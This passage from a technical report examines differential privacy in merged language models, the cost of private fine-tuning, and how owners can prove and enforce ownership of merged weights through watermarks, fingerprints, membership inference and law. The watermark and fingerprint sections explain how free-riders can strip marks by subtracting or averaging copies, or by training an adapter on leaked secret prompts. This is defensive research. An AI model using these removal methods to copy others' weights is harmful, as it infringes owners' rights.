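They also prove a limit on rules that use only the finished weights, not how the owner trained them. Any such deterministic rule must ignore the less private model if it has to meet a target between the two models' levels with the same $\delta$, because some permitted training method could hide a record in exactly the weights that affect the rule's output. Yin and colleagues add that randomised rules must almost ignore that model too, but their formula supports this only for strict targets. For a target of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a less private model with $\varepsilon = 8$, it excludes rules in which changing that model can shift the probability of some result by more than about 10 percentage points. For a target of $\varepsilon =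 1$, the threshold is 63 points, so the formula still allows a randomised rule to depend substantially on the less private model.

None of this limits a consortium whose members hold different people's records. If an owner publishes the same statistic twice, each time with independent noise of standard deviation 1, the average has noise of standard deviation 0.71, so it is more precise and less private than either release. If two hospitals each publish a noisy statistic about their own patients, averaging halves both the first hospital's noise and its patients' influence, then adds half of the other hospital's noise. The average therefore protects the first hospital's patients at least as well as that hospital's own release does.

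Averaging can make contributing more attractive. Liu and colleagues found that in recognising passing vehicles from sensor data, members did better training alone when nobody added noise, but could do better with a shared model when everybody added it. If ten members have learned the same thing, averaging preserves what they learned and shrinks the noise by a factor of about three. Members with different skills don't get this benefit. If eight specialists add their deltas with the same $\lambda$, the merge contains one copy of each skill and the noise from all eight, so the noise relative to each skill is nearly three times as large as in that specialist's own model.

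### What private fine-tuning costs

In recent studies of language models, differential privacy has had effects ranging from a small loss in performance to preventing the model from learning anything. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. They compared supervised training on example answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and a program checks them. The table shows the change in accuracy from before fine-tuning, in percentage points.

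| Task | Supervised, $\varepsilon = 8$ | Reinforcement, $\varepsilon = 8$ | Reinforcement, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH) | −0.4 | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | −0.5 | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| Commonsense questions | +5.0 | +4.7 | +10.5 |

Private reinforcement learning kept roughly 85% to 90% of the gain on maths, though the comparison is inexact because the runs without privacy used different settings. About half of the improvement on MATH came from putting answers in the required format. Tightening $\varepsilon$ from 8 to 1 lowered the MATH score by about 0.6 points. On the commonsense questions, where there was more to learn, privacy removed more than half of the gain. Private supervised training succeeded only on these questions, where each target was a four-token answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that in a long worked solution, the final answer accounts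 for too little of the clipped gradient. By that reasoning, a contributor who trains a classifier may lose less to privacy than one who trains on long reports.

New facts seem particularly hard to learn with differential privacy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles newer than its pretraining data. They then had it write articles on the same topics and measured the percentage of its claims that the real articles supported.

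| Topics | Before fine-tuning | No privacy | $\varepsilon = 16$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.9% | 37.7% | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Science | 52.1% | 56.1% | 53.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI topics, which were mostly new to the model, training with $\varepsilon = 8$ gave no improvement. In a separate test with invented facts, the smallest GPT-2 learned none of them at $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, even when each fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. If a support firm's tickets are valuable because they describe rare faults, private training might therefore remove most of what the firm meant to contribute.

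Accuracy is also sensitive to the choice of $\varepsilon$ when the dataset is small. In *DP-SelFT*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned with only 1,024 records. RoBERTa-Large with LoRA was 74.6% accurate at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 81.2% at $\varepsilon = 10$ on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their method trains only the layers that cope best with noise. It finds those layers using synthetic data, which it generates privately with a small part of the total $\varepsilon$, and the search itself uses no additional $\varepsilon$. For OPT-350M, a smaller model, this raised average accuracy over four tasks from 65.0% to 67.3% at $\varepsilon = 5$. The main comparison doesn't include training without privacy, so it shows the effect of a stricter $\varepsilon$ but not how much accuracy is lost compared with non-private training.

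### Why protecting a whole contributor is so much harder

Record-level differential privacy doesn't hide a dataset's topic or the skill a model learned from it. If every record is a chest scan report, removing one doesn't change the topic, so the privacy guarantee places no useful limit on inferring it. A free-rider can also merge an adapter trained with differential privacy and gain whatever accuracy it has. FlexOlmo recommends training sensitive modules with differential privacy, which protects the people in the data but does little for an owner who wants to stop others from using the module's abilities.

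In principle, a consortium could make the whole contributor the protected unit, so that nobody could tell from the merge whether a given hospital took part. Each member would clip its complete delta to length $C$, and the consortium would have to add enough noise to hide any one delta while keeping the merge usable. At the same $\sigma$, the noise is a thousand times larger relative to the total in a merge of ten contributors than in DP-SGD with 10,000 records, because the merge combines so few deltas. Liu and colleagues add that when every member takes part in every round, the consortium can't gain privacy from random sampling, which would make each member's participation less certain.

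The number of weights makes this worse. By a standard bound, a single merge with $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$ has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 5.3. For adapters with a million weights, noise of that size has a length of about 1,000$C$, while the sum of ten clipped deltas has a length of at most 10$C$. In the maths training by Zhao and colleagues, the noise was only eight to nine times as long as the largest possible signal. Some of that noise could also cancel out over the 50 or 100 rounds of training, which can't happen in a single merge.

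A merge can't both gain a skill that only one member has and hide whether that member took part. This conflict follows from the definition of differential privacy, so better algorithms can't remove it. Suppose a specialist contributes the ability to read a rare type of scan. If merging the other members' weights would have a 1% chance of producing a model with this skill, then at $\varepsilon = 1$ adding the specialist can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, plus $\delta$. Contributor-level privacy is much better suited to thousands of phones that all learn roughly the same thing, because the merge doesn't depend on any one of them.

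## Proving and enforcing ownership of merged weights

Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from copying a skill, and attackers can undo most of the weight transformations meant to block merging. An owner who publishes a model may therefore have to act after the copying, by proving that a merged model contains their delta and enforcing whatever rights they have.

An owner can prove ownership of weights in several ways. A watermark is a small pattern of changes in the weights that only the owner knows how to find. A trained-in response, often called a fingerprint, is a fixed answer the model gives to a secret prompt. An owner who prepared neither can look for natural traits that training leaves in any model, such as better recall of the records it was trained on last.

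### What merging does to a mark

Suppose the owner's delta consists of the skill, $\tau_{skill}$, and a mark, $m$. After a merge with other contributors' deltas $\tau_j$, the difference from the base is

$$\theta_{merge}-\theta_{pre} = \lambda\tau_{skill}+\lambda m+\lambda\sum_j\tau_j$$

Scaling by $\lambda$ weakens the mark, and the other deltas may overwrite it. How much this matters depends on how the owner reads the mark. Suppose the mark is a shift of length 0.1 in a secret random direction across a million weights, and the owner measures how far the merged weights have moved in that direction. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the mark contributes 0.03. Another delta might have a length of 10 even after scaling, but because the secret direction is random, that delta typically contributes only about $10/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.01$. In principle, even a faint watermark can survive if it covers enough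 weights, but the owner needs access to the merged weights to read it.

A free-rider who can estimate the mark $m$ can subtract it. If a seller gives each customer a differently marked copy, two customers can subtract one copy from the other, which cancels the base and the skill and leaves only the difference between the marks. They can also average the two copies, which halves each mark.

A free-rider who learns some of the secret prompts can train an adapter to remove the trained-in responses. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested this with half of the prompts leaked. The adapter could erase memorised answers to the leaked prompts. But models fingerprinted with two versions of the paper's own method, which splits the fingerprint across natural-sounding prompts, still gave the intended answer to at least 70% and 80% of the unleaked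 prompts, respectively. An owner should therefore use many prompts and reveal only a few in any one dispute.

### The 2024 test of a watermark and a fingerprint

*Have You Merged My Model?* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to test whether such marks survive merging. Its watermark is stored in the part of each weight that rounding discards. With a rounding step of 0.1, for example, the owner can change a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and it will still round to 0.5. The rounded model works normally, while the full-precision model answers every prompt with "You have activated the watermark". Averaging the marked weight with another model's 0.61 gives 0.575, compared with 0.565 without the mark. Merging has therefore halved the mark's shift from 0.02 to 0.01, while the other model has shifted the weight by 0.045.

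The fingerprint was a fixed answer to eight secret prompts. Cong and colleagues put each mark in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, then merged the marked model with WizardMath, a maths model built on the same base. The skill worth copying was refusing harmful requests. The chat model refused 78% of them before it was marked, compared with 22% for WizardMath. The table shows merges by task arithmetic, in which the mixing weights given to the two models add up to 1.

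| Weight of the marked model | Watermarked: refusals | Watermarked: mark found | Fingerprinted: refusals | Fingerprinted: mark found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 0% | 30% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0% | 28% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 58% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 68% | 2.5% | 66% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 43.5% | 58% | 100% |

A free-rider could copy most of the watermarked model's refusals and leave almost no trace of the watermark. The fingerprint disappeared completely only at merging weights where the merged model refused no more often than WizardMath alone, so removing the fingerprint by dilution also removed the copied refusals. Cong and colleagues tested four merging methods and counted a merge as useful if it kept at least 70% of each model's score on its own speciality. In the useful merges, the fingerprint worked every time, but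 the watermark appeared in at most 22.5% of answers.

The test used one pair of models, with 50 questions for each skill. Task arithmetic erased this fingerprint at a scale of 0.2, and merges of many specialists can use a scale that low. At the same scale, the fingerprint survived in 87.5% of cases under TIES, a merging method that keeps each delta's largest changes and averages only those that agree in sign. This is probably because TIES doesn't dilute a large change that only one model made.

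### Ordinary text as a fingerprint

Secret prompts often look odd, so a free-rider who runs the merged model as a service can filter them out. Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, avoid this by using membership inference on the owner's behalf. The owner fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary texts, such as news articles, and later checks whether a suspect model remembers them. The method has four steps:

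1. The owner trains a LoRA adapter on the 100 texts to mark the model, and a separate reference model on 1,000 other texts from the same source.
2. For each marked text, the owner makes five pairs of variants by replacing 30% of the tokens with similar ones.
3. The owner asks the suspect model for the log-probability of the text and its variants. A memorised text should be much more probable than its variants.
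4. The owner subtracts the same gap in the reference model, which corrects for texts that any model would find easy to predict.

For a text $x$ with variants $x_k^+$ and $x_k^-$, the gap is

$$v(x)=\log p(x)-\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log p(x_k^+)+\log p(x_k^-)\right]$$

where $K$ is the number of pairs, and the score is $v_{suspect}(x)-v_{ref}(x)$. The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order but still treats high scores as evidence of memorisation. Read literally, it would pick out the texts that the model remembers least.

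On four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the test recognised 97% to 100% of the marked texts while flagging at most 5% of texts the model hadn't seen. To test merging, Xu and colleagues combined a marked Mistral-7B with Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. They used task arithmetic and TIES, each with and without DARE, which randomly drops part of each delta and enlarges the rest. They report that the fingerprint remained effective in all four kinds of merge, even when the marked model had a weight of only 0.1. They didn't test merges of many specialists.

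Further fine-tuning reduced recognition more in some cases. After training on three collections of instructions, the share of recognised texts ranged from 15% to 98%. But the 5% false-alarm rate applies to single texts, and an owner can combine the evidence from all 100. An unrelated model should produce about five false alarms. If the owner chose the texts at random and their results are independent, it would produce 18 or more only about twice in a million tries, so even a recognition rate of 18% could be strong evidence.

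The owner must be able to show that it chose the texts before the dispute began, because anyone can search a finished model for texts that it happens to predict well. Publishing a cryptographic digest of the list before releasing the model would prove this without revealing the texts. The texts can be public. For example, a hospital that trained with differential privacy could later train the model on public news articles without weakening the guarantee for its patients.

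This method needs log-probabilities for individual tokens, which many services don't provide. Xu and colleagues also note that nobody has systematically studied attacks that try to erase memorised texts to evade fingerprinting.

### Traces that need no preparation

Models tend to memorize data from late in training better than data from early in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this tendency to test whether a suspect model derives from the owner's. The owner checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probabilities to records that came later in the owner's training run. If the owner shuffled the records at random, an unrelated model's probabilities don't depend on their order. With ten records, the chance that those probabilities rise in exactly the right order is 1 in 3.6 million. A real test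 looks for a much weaker pattern across many more records, but the owner can calculate the probability of a false match in the same way. The calculation works whatever the records contain, so the owner doesn't have to guess how an unrelated model would behave.

The tests included more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) reports that the method still works after fine-tuning or averaging models' weights. But all the contributors to a merge usually start from the same base, so a match with the base's training order can't tell them apart. A contributor would have to use the order of its own fine-tuning records. There are far fewer of these, and several passes over them in different orders might blur the pattern.

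Comparing a service's outputs with those of the public base model can provide more specific evidence. In *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) send the same inputs to a service with a private adapter and to their own copy of the base. They subtract one set of outputs from the other, summarise the differences in a signature, and use a classifier to decide whether two signatures come from the same adapter. To make the test difficult, they compare each adapter with others trained separately for the same task, with the same rank and on the same layers of BERT.

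The classifier's AUC was 94.0%. At a threshold that recognised 95% of true matches, it also wrongly matched 10% of the other pairs. If one suspect service in a hundred really uses the stolen adapter, only 9% of the services it flags will be using it. A match is useful for choosing which services to investigate, but would be weak evidence on its own. These figures come from only five test adapters, and the method needs detailed output scores and the same base model as the service. The tests covered services that each run one adapter, so they don't establish whether an adapter would still be recognisable after merging.

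### What rights an owner has in the weights

No court has yet ruled on merged weights, and it is unclear whether weights qualify for copyright. EU law requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, made through free and creative choices. A contributor chooses the data and training settings, but an algorithm calculates the weights. US law also requires a human author. A provision of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, but the government has consulted on repealing that provision. A delta seems even harder to protect as a separate work, because subtracting the base involves no creative choice.

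The EU also protects databases that took a substantial investment to assemble. The investment must be in collecting existing material, not in creating new data, and the items in the database must be individually accessible. This protection might cover a firm's collection of support tickets but is unlikely to cover the weights trained on them.

Trade-secret law doesn't require creativity. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information qualifies if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. An adapter that a firm sends only to an isolated service could meet all three conditions. Uploading the weights to a public hub ends their secrecy and, if the base is public, also ends the secrecy of the delta. The directive also allows people to study and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid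 duty not to. So someone who infers the subject of the training data from published weights probably hasn't misused a trade secret.

Sharing weights with a few partners doesn't necessarily end protection. Members of a consortium can agree to keep one another's weights confidential and not to subtract merges. A marketplace seller needs a similar agreement before the buyer receives the first merge. Without one, the seller may find it hard to argue that it took reasonable steps.

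Whether a licence can be enforced depends partly on the unsettled question of whether copyright protects weights. If it does, a free-rider who copies them outside the licence infringes the copyright, even without having agreed to the terms. If it doesn't, the licence can work only as a contract, which normally binds only those who accepted it. A free-rider who clicked to accept the terms could then be liable for breaking them, but someone who later downloads the merge from the free-rider might owe the original contributor nothing.

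Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow merging, including for commercial use, as long as the user keeps the required notices. The OpenRAIL licences, which apply to many published models, define derivatives broadly enough to include another model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns of the original's weights or outputs. This definition explicitly includes distillation and would probably cover a merge made to copy a skill. When a merge combines models with conflicting licences, its creator may have no lawful way to distribute it. Many contributors on public hubs haven't set any licence terms.

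### Whether a model contains copies of its training works

Contributors may have a different claim if they own the copyright in the training data. In November 2025, courts in England and Germany considered whether a model can contain copies of the works it was trained on.

The English case was *Getty Images v Stability AI*, about the image generator Stable Diffusion. By trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence the model was trained in the UK, so it dropped its claims about training. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that this left a claim of secondary infringement, under which it can be unlawful to import or deal with an article that one has reason to believe is an infringing copy. The judge accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so the rule could apply to a file of weights. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty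 Images (US) Inc. and Others*, identifies the ruling on intangible articles as one of the main points of guidance. But this claim failed because the judge held that a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" isn't an infringing copy, in a passage quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*.

A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German collecting society for composers and lyricists. Heuking's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) reports that the chatbot could reproduce well-known German lyrics largely faithfully. The court held that memorising the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user were both acts of reproduction. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025), the court accepted that the exception for text and data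 mining covers copying to create the training material, but held that it doesn't cover training the model.

The rulings conflict less directly than their outcomes suggest, because the English judge was considering a model that stored no works and the Munich court one that had memorised them. Both are under appeal. Tobitt (2025) reports that the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if nobody made an actual copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing for late 2026. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Munich court that ruled against OpenAI also ruled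 largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, a music generator, though that ruling isn't final either.

Neither court decided who owns the weights. Their reasoning helps a contributor only if the contributor holds the copyright in the training texts and the merged model still reproduces them. By the same reasoning, if a contributor's delta has memorised someone else's articles, both the contributor and anyone who copies the merged model might be infringing that person's copyright.

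A contributor could perhaps use the Munich ruling by training its model to recite a long text that the contributor had written. If a merged model still recited the text, the contributor might have a copyright claim even if the weights themselves were not protected. Nobody has tested this idea technically or in court.

### Which delta, and how much of it

A trained-in response can show convincingly that a merge contains the owner's model, or a model derived from it, but it's a poor measure of how much of that model the merge used. In their test, Cong and colleagues found the fingerprint 100% of the time at weights of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the detection rate didn't distinguish between those weights.

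Someone who has the merged weights can estimate the amount by finding the scales $\lambda_i$ that make

$$\left\lVert(\theta_{merge}-\theta_{pre})-\sum_i\lambda_i\tau_i\right\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. In the toy model from the first section, A's delta was (0.2, 0, −0.3, 0), B's was (0, 0.4, 0.1, 0), and the merge differed from the base by (0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0). Fitting both deltas gives exactly 0.5 for each. If only A's delta is available, the best fit is 0.38, because A and B pull the third weight in opposite directions.

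The calculation can also point to someone who wasn't involved. Suppose C, who took no part in the merge, trained on data similar to A's and has the delta (0.2, 0.1, −0.3, 0). C's delta alone gives a scale of 0.5 and fits the merge better than A's or B's alone. Only a comparison that includes both true contributors shows that C's delta isn't needed. On a public hub, an owner may not know who the other contributors are or have their weights.

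*modelDNA* (2026) applies a similar test to samples of models' weights. It measures how much of the unexplained difference disappears when a second parent is added to the best single one. The score is near 1 for an exact merge, about 0.4 for a merge that someone fine-tuned afterwards, and about 0.25 for a separate fine-tune of one candidate parent. The tool reports a merge only if the score is at least 0.30 and may otherwise label the result ambiguous, so the margin for recognising a merge after further training is small. If the free-rider distilled the model instead, the copy may not contain the owner's delta.

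Even an accurate scale wouldn't determine how much a free-rider owes, because two deltas with a scale of 0.5 can improve the merged model by very different amounts. Measuring that improvement would require a separate valuation, such as the Shapley values used in marketplaces.

A published list of a merge's ingredients isn't reliable evidence either. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked six public adapters listed as being for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One had been made for a different base model, and merging it with the others lowered accuracy on school maths by 21.7 percentage points, compared with 9.2 points when a valid adapter replaced it. Another had an empty delta, so a merge that listed it as one of four ingredients would contain only three.
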